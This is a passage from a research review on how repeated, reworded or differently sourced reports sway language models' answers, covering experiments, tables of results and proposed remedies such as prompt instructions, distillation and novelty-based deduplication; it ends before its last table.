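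Schuster and colleagues do not present this order as correct. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. An individual can know more than an institution, which can also have reasons to mislead.

Newer models also respond to the reliability of a source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly, this time adding a claim in favor of a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

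A ranking of four general source types leaves out the reputations of individual sources, which also affect models' choices. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. All 12 favored items from Walmart over equally suitable items from an average site, but only two favored Target, which is the same kind of shop. The models chose an item that met one fewer requirement than another about 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a site the model tended to avoid. When the sites were swapped, they chose the worse item about 2% of the time.

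### Repeated text or more sources?

Earlier studies found that models tend to side with the majority of the documents they read. But documents that form a majority usually repeat the same claim, so a model could be responding to the number of sources or to the amount of repeated text. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by setting one government table against social media users in three ways. The table shows the average shift in source preference score across the 13 models, in percentage points, relative to a baseline of one government table against one user's table.

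| What the model saw against the government table | Copies of the users' table | Users named | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together on one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

In the same invented example, if the registry's average score fell from 14 against one user to −16 when that user's table appeared twice, the shift would be 30 points.

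The models responded more to repetition than to the number of sources. Showing the same user's table again shifted the score by 30.0 points, and giving the second copy to a different user added only 3.9 more. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect, and the models kept their original preference for the government. If the models were counting sources, the two settings with two users would have produced similar shifts, and one user's repeated table would have produced none.

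The setting that attributes one table to two users is an imperfect control, because a model could treat them as joint authors of a single report. The result for one user's repeated table does not depend on that comparison. A user who posts the same table twice adds no evidence, so the 30-point shift is repetition bias. Llama-3.1-70B was the only model that still preferred the government when one user repeated the table, but it also switched when the two copies came from different users.

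Most models also favored an unattributed table shown twice over a table from a named source shown once, although all of them had preferred the named source when each table appeared once. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source for the competing table weakened the effect but usually didn't overcome it.

Psychologists have also studied repetition and source credibility together in people, for example in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020). Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which repetition outweighed source credibility. In data pooled by Ye and colleagues, however, cues such as an unreliable speaker removed the illusory truth effect.

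### When the names matter more than the copies

A later experiment found a different pattern in one of the same models. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true or false. The models could not check the claims, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so accepting a claim after one report is not necessarily a mistake. The informative result is how much acceptance rose when the model saw copies of that report.

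The table shows what percentage of 80 false claims each model accepted. In the last three rows, the copies came from three different outlets.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
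| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |

Three copies of a claim from one outlet did not make Llama-3.2-3B more likely to accept it, but the same copies from three outlets raised its acceptance from 6% to 71%. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, however, this model was among the 12 that favored a table repeated by one user. The difference in tasks could explain this, since a model choosing between two tables has to pick one, and a second copy can affect which one it picks, while a model judging a single claim can answer "false".

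Neither pattern shows a model weighing evidence correctly. Three outlets that print identical text almost certainly took it from one source, so the jump to 71% is probably a mistake too, though a more understandable one because the prompt named three outlets. phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, responded to both the copies and the extra outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not respond significantly to either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise.

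Both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when the copies were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when they were attributed to three invented outlets. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three competing news organizations may have looked suspicious.

### Telling a model to discount repetition

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each answer and assess those sources' credibility before deciding. In another version they added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". Both instructions moved the models back toward the more credible source, and the version that mentioned repetition worked slightly better.

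Neither instruction was enough in most cases. With the instruction about repetition, only Llama-3.1-70B, the model that had already resisted one user's repeated table, returned to the order of preference it had shown without repeated tables. In the Qwen models, the credibility instruction reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users with separate tables. This is the right direction because a second user, unlike a second copy from the same user, might be an additional source.

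The experiment by Metales and colleagues shows that a model can overreact to information about sources. Given a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story, a model should have treated them as one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it should have accepted about 64% with the note, but it accepted none. It also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It evidently took the note as a general warning against the claim. phi4 and Llama-3.2-3B did not change their answers significantly.

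Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's overreaction came from having to answer "true" or "false". When the researchers also allowed "unsure", the model gave that answer for 89% of the claims after a single report and for all of them after three copies with the note. These two results are much closer together than the ones from the true-or-false version, and "unsure" is a reasonable response to one unverified report about a stranger.

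Telling the models where the reports came from lowered acceptance at least as much as telling them what to conclude, except with phi4. Llama-3.2-3B's acceptance fell from 71% to 42% when it was given a table, without instructions, that listed the same wire-story number for every report. With the explicit note telling it what to conclude, acceptance was 74%.

Instructions to check the quality of evidence can have a similar side effect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and one source supported its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible. The researchers scored how closely the model's own estimate followed that source, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the statistics were consistent lowered its score by 0.15 when they were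 impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket skepticism, which describes Sonnet well but is too strong for Claude Opus 4.5, whose score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones.

### Training a model to ignore the second copy

Because instructions were not enough, Schuster and colleagues also tried changing a model's parameters. They used Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the experiment, and knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). Both started as the same model. The teacher stayed fixed, while training adjusted a small set of parameters added to the student.

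Each training example consisted of two prompts. One showed two conflicting tables once each, with their sources. The other was identical except that one table appeared twice. The teacher answered the prompt without repetition, and its probabilities for A and B became the target. The student answered both prompts, and training adjusted its additional parameters to bring both answers closer to that target. The student thus learned to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model would have answered it without the repetition.

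If U is the prompt without repetition and R is the prompt with it, the quantity that training reduces is

L = λ D(teacher(U) ‖ student(U)) + (1 − λ) D(teacher(U) ‖ student(R)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of p and the student gives it q, then

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

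The first term of L keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalizes any change that comes from repetition, and λ sets the balance between them. (A preprint of the paper prints the second term with U and R the other way round. That would train the student to answer unrepeated prompts as if they contained a repetition, which is the opposite of what the researchers describe.)

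Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.6 when each table appears once. Before training, the student is identical to the teacher, so the first term is zero. If repeating the user's table lowers the student's probability for the government's answer to 0.3, the divergence in the second term is 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. If training raises that probability to 0.55, the divergence falls to about 0.005.

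After this stage, the researchers briefly trained the student on the first term alone, to restore source preferences it might have lost. The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, along with entities the student had not seen in training, so the student could not succeed by memorizing particular sources or facts.

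Schuster and colleagues found that training worked best in combination with the credibility instruction. When a government agency's table competed with a repeated table that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The small student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government.

Another limitation of the method is that its training examples contained second copies of reports but no second source with new information, so the student had no opportunity to learn when a further report should change its answer. A model could do well on these examples by ignoring everything after the first report on each side.

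Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on reports of new observations and reports that passed on earlier ones. Their prompts described measurements bearing on a yes-or-no question, gave each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and stated which kind each report was. This information was enough to calculate the correct probability exactly. Training penalized the model for changing its answer after a report that only passed on old evidence, or for changing it by the wrong amount after a new observation.

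For comparison, the researchers trained the same models only on the correct probabilities for individual prompts. Eight reports that added no new information typically changed the odds these models gave to an answer by a factor of about 3, compared with about 1.1 under the new method. The new method also reduced the error in the models' response to new evidence, by 41% in Qwen3-4B and 44% in Phi-4-mini.

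The clearest test used pairs of reports with the same author and the same result, where one was a new observation and the other a copy. On a scale where 0 means that a model responds to both in the same way and 1 means that it distinguishes them by the correct amount, Qwen3-4B scored 0.03 when trained only on correct answers and 0.78 when trained with the new method. The new method depends on prompts that state where each report came from, and web pages often don't include this information.

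A remedy can also reduce repetition bias by making a model less willing to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Tests of any remedy for repetition bias should therefore include cases where the model should change its answer.

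### How far the results extend

In the main experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the models had to choose between two answers. They could not reason in writing first, report that the sources disagreed or decline to choose. Larger models can do better with that freedom, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did in Kurfalı and Östling's pilot. It is unclear how many of the 13 models would have pointed out, if allowed, that a social media user and a civil registry gave different birth dates.

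The tables also removed differences in writing style, which can make one real document more convincing than another. This made the comparison of sources cleaner. It also made the copies unusually easy to recognize, because every row was identical, yet most models still favored them.

Because the facts were fictional and equally plausible, the models could rely only on the tables. Repetition probably has less influence when a model already has a firm answer. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, phi4 accepted 90% of false claims about invented people after three copies of a report, but only 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts. The copies still had some effect on the second group, since phi4 accepted 7% of those claims with no report.

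One objection to the training remedy is that a search system could delete duplicate documents before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues agree that this would have worked in their experiment, where every copy was exact, but they reply that duplicates are harder to identify in real document collections and that deleting them without regard to their source would be inappropriate. Even when the copies are exact, a filter that compares only the text would treat the same table from two users the same as one user's table shown twice, and would discard the information that a second user had given the same answer. However, the researchers have not tested their own method on real documents either, and they say they do not know whether it would work as well there.

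## One argument reworded against several independent arguments

A search system can delete exact copies of a document by comparing their text, but it can easily miss the same argument in different words. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether such rewordings persuade a model, and whether they work better than several different passages that support the same answer. Four models changed their answers more often after reading rewordings of one passage than after passages from different web pages. Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect. The experiment shows that rewordings can change answers, but the evidence that they do so more often than independent arguments is much weaker.

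### The GroupQA experiment

Naphade built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions that people dispute or often get wrong, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" GPT-4o wrote the questions. Naphade turned each one into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and took the most relevant passage from each page. Other models labeled each passage as supporting "yes" or "no" and graded its strength. This produced 15,058 passages, about nine per question, split almost evenly between the two answers. The passages don't include a source or date.

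In the main comparison, each model read up to ten passages that all supported the opposite of its prior answer. The passages were either distinct texts from the web or GPT-4o's rewordings of a single passage. The table gives the flip rates and, for answers that changed, the average number of passages it took to change them.

| Model | Flip rate, distinct (%) | Flip rate, reworded (%) | Passages needed, distinct | Passages needed, reworded |
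|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade reports that, for Llama, distinct passages changed more answers than rewordings when there were one or two of them, but fewer when there were several. The last two columns fit this pattern in all four models, since distinct passages that changed an answer did so sooner than rewordings.

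The questions are contested, so a model that has read four good arguments against its view may be right to give it up. But a second rewording adds no evidence to the first, so any flip it causes is repetition bias. The averages in the table give a minimum for the share of flips that came after the first passage. If all of Gemini's flips came at either the first or the tenth passage, an average of 2.24 would mean that (2.24 − 1)/9, or about 14%, came at the tenth. Any other pattern would put a larger share after the first passage. The minimum is 7% for Llama and 11% for the other two models. Some of these flips may have happened because a later rewording was clearer than the first, but the argument was the same.

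### Do rewordings really work better?

Naphade averaged the results over a random subset of 200 questions. If each flip rate rests on all 200 and the two conditions count as separate samples, the standard error of the difference between rates p and q is

√[p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200],

or about 4.6 percentage points for Gemini. Gemini's gap of 11.9 points is 2.6 times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap is a borderline case at 2.0 standard errors, while Llama's and Qwen's are only about 1.5 and 1.4. (Only one of the eight rates works out to a whole number of questions out of 200, so the true numbers must differ somewhat.) Comparing the conditions question by question would probably give a more precise result. It also helps that all four gaps point the same way, though less than it would if each model had answered different questions.

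The difference in the number of passages is harder to dismiss. GroupQA averages only 4.6 passages per answer, so most questions did not have ten distinct passages to read, but GPT-4o can write any number of rewordings. If a flip at any point counted, the models had more chances to flip in the reworded condition. This could produce both the higher flip rate for rewordings and the crossover, even if the models had no preference for repeated arguments. Giving the models the same number of passages in both conditions on every question would show whether this explains the results.

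Distinct passages are not necessarily independent arguments, since two web pages can rely on the same report. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Some GroupQA passages are barely arguments. One published example, labeled as evidence that the diamond industry does not help mining regions, is a reference to a journal article. The labelers graded about three quarters of the passages as weak. The passages chosen for rewording came from the same collection, so they were not necessarily stronger, but a set of distinct passages may mix a good argument with several irrelevant ones.

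Two of Naphade's other conclusions also need qualifying. Naphade concludes that step-by-step reasoning does not help. It changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, but Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered. The models may have been defending that answer, and reasoning beforehand could have a different effect. Naphade also concludes that larger models change their answers less in response to evidence. The formula fitted to ten models predicts an average shift of about 12 percentage points for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the shift given for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.74 points. That figure seems to be the difference between the model's average answers before and after reading, in which shifts toward "yes" and "no" cancel out. Llama's flip rates differ little from those of the much smaller DeepSeek model.

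### Do models prefer machine-written text?

A model wrote the rewordings, so they differed from the web passages in style as well as in content. Language models often favor machine-written text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports that when a passage written by a model contradicted one found by a search, models tended to favor the machine-written passage, even if a different model had written it. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of products or scientific papers mostly picked those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those written by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed that experiment and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A general preference for machine-written text could therefore have made GPT-4o's rewordings more persuasive to all four of Naphade's models, even though none of them came from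 OpenAI.

Other evidence conflicts with this. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found the preference when models judged the quality of texts, but not when they used passages to answer questions. Naphade's crossover is also hard to explain by style alone. If machine-written prose were more persuasive in itself, Llama should have flipped more often after one reworded passage than after one web passage, but it flipped more often after the web passage.

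Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) test the effect of rewording more cleanly in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked four models 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models had to find the answers in the documents they were given. Every document contained enough information for GPT-4o to answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column comes from a separate comparison of document types, which used a slightly different set of questions.

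| Model | One original | One rewording | Five copies | Five rewordings | Five different documents | One encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 |

Every model gave slightly fewer correct answers with a single rewording than with the original, so machine-written prose did not make the information easier to use. Five rewordings led to about the same accuracy as one original, while five different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points.

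Ross and colleagues attribute that gain to diversity, and the gain persisted for Llama-3.1-8B on 252 questions where no document contained the answer's exact words or a close match. But the five documents always came from five genres, including encyclopedia articles, which models used best. A single encyclopedia article accounts for most of the gain in the Llama models and all of it in Gemma. The models may have benefited just from having at least one document that was easy to use.

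These results don't contradict Naphade's. The models here had no prior answer to give up and read nothing that conflicted with the documents, so the experiment measures whether repetition helps a model find an answer, not whether it persuades the model. The results do make it less likely that GPT-4o's style explains the whole gap in Naphade's results. The best control would be to have GPT-4o reword each of the distinct web passages once, so that both conditions contained only machine-written text.

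Style may matter more at an earlier stage, when a search system chooses which passages the model will read. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that machine-written passages are more predictable to a language model than human ones, and that search models tend to score predictable passages higher. But in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), one search model, E5, favored machine-written text on one set of questions and human text on another before its final training. After that training, it favored machine-written text on both. Someone who publishes many machine-written rewordings online might therefore get a disproportionate number of them into the context window.

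### When the prompt states where reports come from

The GroupQA passages gave models almost nothing from which to judge independence, so Naphade's conclusion that models rely on cues such as frequency and don't value independent evidence is too broad. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used fictional scenarios that contained conflicting reports and stated which original record, such as a photograph or a log, each report was based on. The researchers first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same record, and finally gave the second speaker a separate record. The table shows how far each step shifted the models' choices, in percentage points.

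| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

Adding a separate record had a much larger effect than repeating a report in most of these models. Claude Opus 4.7 is a partial exception, since repetition moved it by 17 points. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol in the opposite direction, as if it counted against the report.

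However, telling a model that several reports share an origin often fails to stop the repetition from swaying it, whether the reports are reworded or identical. Metales and colleagues gave models three differently worded reports of a false claim about an invented person, with a note that all three were rewrites of one story. phi4 accepted 99% of these claims, compared with 21% after a single report. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 57% and 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro again overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of claims after one report and all of them after three reports without the note, but only 36% after three reports with it. Each report named a different outlet, which also makes phi4 and Llama more likely to accept a claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure in medicine, where models gave too much weight to two reports of the same trial even when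 they recognized the connection.

### Removing rewordings before the model reads them

Naphade proposes three remedies: removing duplicates, retrieving opposing passages, and shuffling the documents. Naphade did not test any of them as remedies, but other experiments from 2026 are relevant to all three.

Removing duplicates is the most direct remedy, provided that software can recognize them. Metales and colleagues first tried a standard detector, which compares the five-word sequences in two articles. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded, because hardly any five-word sequences survived. Software that compares meaning can mistake independent articles for duplicates, since two reporters who cover the same event produce articles with nearly the same meaning. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented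 Generation System* (2026) describes the central problem as telling a duplicate from a passage on the same topic.

The solution that Metales and colleagues propose relies on names, numbers, dates and quotations. A rewording usually keeps them, while an independent reporter usually adds new ones. They define the novelty of a later report as

N = (items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one) / (all items in the later report)

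and treat the later report as a copy if N is below 0.4. For example, a report with ten names and figures, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2 and counts as a copy. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the machine-written rewordings, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

To test whether this protects a model, the researchers inserted true and false claims into real news articles. Each false claim appeared in an article and ten rewordings of it. A model judged each claim using either all the reports or only the earliest report in each group of detected copies. The table gives the percentage of claims it accepted.

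| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, copies removed | Llama-3.2-3B, all reports | Llama-3.2-3B, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reworded | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

This is a large improvement, with very little downside for phi4. Llama stopped accepting almost a third of the true claims it had previously accepted, because repetition had been increasing its acceptance of those too.

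The method has clear limits. An attacker can add invented names and figures, as the second row shows. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add details, and the test identified only 17% of such articles as sharing a source. The method also doesn't guard against separate sources that agree to spread the same falsehood. A report that contradicts an earlier one can contain the same names ("the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied"), so the filter might delete the passage that would be most useful to the model. General arguments like those in GroupQA often contain few names or figures, so their rewordings would probably be harder to detect.

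Developers can instead leave every report in the prompt and tell the model to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that this can backfire. In its test, two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors were correlated between reports from the same source.

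Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely, and that a source that is right 65% of the time reports "yes" three times. If its errors are independent, like those of three separate measurements, the odds of yes are (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.86. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability is 0.65. A model that counts the source once will assign 0.65 in both cases.

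Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once almost perfectly. When the reports had independent errors, this made their answers worse, raising their mean squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it improved when the later reports only repeated earlier ones. Counting each source once therefore works for rewordings of a single argument, but it discards evidence when one source has made several observations.

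### Opposing passages and shuffled order

Naphade supports retrieving opposing passages with a variation of the main experiment, in which the models first received one passage for each answer and then more passages for one side. They changed their answers less often than in the main experiment and needed more evidence to do so. Rewordings also lost their influence sooner than distinct passages, but only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently. Smaller models sometimes still responded more to rewordings than to distinct passages.

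Adding an opposing passage makes sense for a contested question, but it can do harm when one side is wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 on questions they could already answer. Both models abandoned correct answers more often even when only one of three passages was incorrect. A system that always looks for opposing passages would have to find one claiming that vaccines cause autism, and some models would accept the claim. Retrieving opposing passages is therefore safer when the system can judge their quality.

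Shuffling addresses the effect of passage order, which is separate from the effect of repetition. In Naphade's experiment, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its prior answer when the passage supporting that answer came first. The direction of this bias varies by model, as it did with the invented capitals. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, putting a report first made InternVL3.5-14B choose that report's answer 39 points more often and Qwen3.5-27B 44 points less often, while order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol. Shuffling evens out these preferences over many answers, but any single answer still depends on the order the model was given. A developer could ask the same question several times with different orders and combine the answers, though this would cost more. The repeated passages would still be in the prompt, and if nine of ten passages are rewordings of one argument, a random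 order puts one of them first nine times out of ten.

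## Claims repeated in training data

Removing rewordings from a prompt does not affect the claims a model learned in training, which shape its prior answer to every user. When researchers train models on contradictory versions of a fact, the models usually favor the more frequent version, and several thousand documents can be enough to replace a model's answer on a plausible subject with a false one. It is hard to say whether this is an illusory truth effect, because a claim's frequency in a large body of text is often good evidence that it is true.

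### How copies change the parameters

During training, a model assigns a probability p to each token that comes next in a text. The loss on that token is −log p, which is large when p is small, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The gradient on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a claim changes the model most when the model assigns its tokens low probability. Further copies have less effect as that probability rises.

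Contradictory texts push in opposite directions. Suppose that a share f of the texts about giraffe pregnancies give 300 days and the rest give 425. If the model gives 300 a probability of p and 425 the remainder, its average loss is

−f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = f. With three texts for 300 days and one for 425, training pulls p toward 0.75, and software that always picks the most likely token will answer 300 every time.

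If three texts assert a claim and one denies it, a model that reproduces those frequencies gives the claim a probability of 0.75, whether the three texts report separate measurements or copy one another. Suppose each source is four times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. Three independent reports against one should then give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the three are copies, the evidence is one report against one, and the probability should be 0.5. Training still rewards the model for answering 0.75 in both cases, because its objective is to predict text.

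A model can compare copies of a claim that appear together in its context window. In training, it processes the copies in separate steps, among a vast number of other texts. Afterwards it has no record of how many there were or where they came from, except for any source names it learned along with the claim. To undo the effect, a developer has to change the model's parameters again.

### Correct and false answers in set proportions

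Real models also pick up clues about which texts to follow, so they don't necessarily match frequencies exactly. The most direct tests use small models trained from scratch, because the researcher knows everything in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, generated math problems with worked solutions. Some solutions were correct, and the others applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

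When half of the solutions in the training data were false, a model with 3.5 million parameters favored the false solution on 52.8% of test problems, which is close to chance. The figure was 72.2% when 60% were false, 85.3% at 70%, and 90.4% at 80%. These figures are shares of problems rather than probabilities, so a model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would favor the false solution on every problem once false solutions were in the majority.

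Models showed no detectable preference for correct solutions over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. With equal numbers of each, models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters gave the correct solution between 49.3% and 50.7% of the probability. Smaller models gave it somewhat less, in one set of tests as little as 43.5%, which Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models also didn't favor accurate Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which Krestnikov had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution. With that rule, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct version 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

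Models favored errors less when the errors varied from problem to problem. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model of the same size assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct solution, although correct solutions made up only 20% of the data. When errors are scattered, each one is also less common. If 20% of texts give the right answer and the other 80% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 8% of texts, so the right answer is still the most likely. If the 80% all give the same wrong answer, that answer is much more likely than the right one.

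When writing their own solutions, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems if the errors in their training data had been random and 35.5% if the errors had followed a consistent rule. In both cases, they had trained on equal numbers of correct and false solutions. These models are tiny and learned only from math problems, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the reasoning about split errors applies at any size, and it explains why different mistakes by thousands of people do less damage than a single mistake repeated on thousands of pages.

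### Whether the type of source matters

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for features of a text that might make a model favor it over another when both appear equally often. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts, such as birthplace and employer. Each set appeared in five texts in a single style. They then trained LLaMA-2-7B further on all the texts and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

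The model favored the newspaper version over the version written like a novel 63.9% of the time, and over the social media version 60.7% of the time. It favored correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not simply matching styles.

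The researchers suspected that models favor a style because texts in that style tended to agree with other texts in earlier training. To test this, they added ten unattributed biographies for some of the invented people. When half of these supported the newspaper version and half the novel version, the model no longer preferred the newspaper version. When nine of the ten supported the novel version, it preferred the novel version. The effect carried over to people with only one biography in each style, so repeating some claims changed how the model treated claims that were not repeated.

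That behavior is sensible if the ten biographies come from people who checked the facts, but here they were rewordings of the same invented details. Publishing many copies of an outlet's claims might therefore lead a model to give more weight to the outlet's other claims, although nobody has shown this outside fictional biographies.

Frequency can also mislead when facts change, because the old answer has had longer to accumulate. Far more web pages name a long-serving president than a successor who took office last month. Two earlier studies, MULAN and DynamicQA, disagreed about whether a document in the prompt corrects changing facts or permanent ones more easily. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applied each study's method to the other's data. On MULAN's questions, a contradictory passage shifted Llama 2's answers more for changing facts than for permanent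 ones (7.1 against 6.0 on DynamicQA's measure of persuasion). On DynamicQA's questions, it shifted them slightly less for changing facts (6.6 against 6.9).

Dey and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to DynamicQA's use of Wikipedia edit counts to identify changing facts. This method wrongly classified some permanent facts, such as who directed a film, as changing. MULAN's result is therefore more reliable, and it suggests that search can correct many outdated prior answers. Neither the original studies nor the new one varied how often each answer appeared in training.

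### Familiar conclusions

McKenna, Li and colleagues found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) that models accept bad inferences when the conclusion is familiar. They asked models whether one statement follows from another, then replaced the first statement so that the second usually did not follow. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas.

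LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, the model Griffin and colleagues tested) and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept a faulty inference when they had separately labeled its conclusion true. LLaMA and PaLM were not trained on human feedback, so the tendency must come from learning to predict text.

But the researchers could not search the training data, and used each model's answer of true, false or unknown to decide whether a conclusion was familiar. A model can call a statement true that was not in its training data. The result therefore shows that prior answers interfere with reasoning, much as people accept weak arguments for things they already believe, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition.

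When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in valid inferences with random common ones, GPT-3.5 recognized 55.3% of the inferences instead of 92.3%, although the logic had not changed. With every name hidden, the models still accepted faulty inferences 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the conclusion used a more common phrase than the premise. This slightly resembles a fluency effect, but it could also be a reasonable shortcut, since valid inferences often go from a rare, specific word ("sprint") to a common, general one ("run").

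### The same text or different texts

In people, paraphrased repetition raises perceived truth at least as much as verbatim repetition. In training data, whether a claim is paraphrased or repeated verbatim can determine whether a model can use it at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

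The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 124 million parameters.

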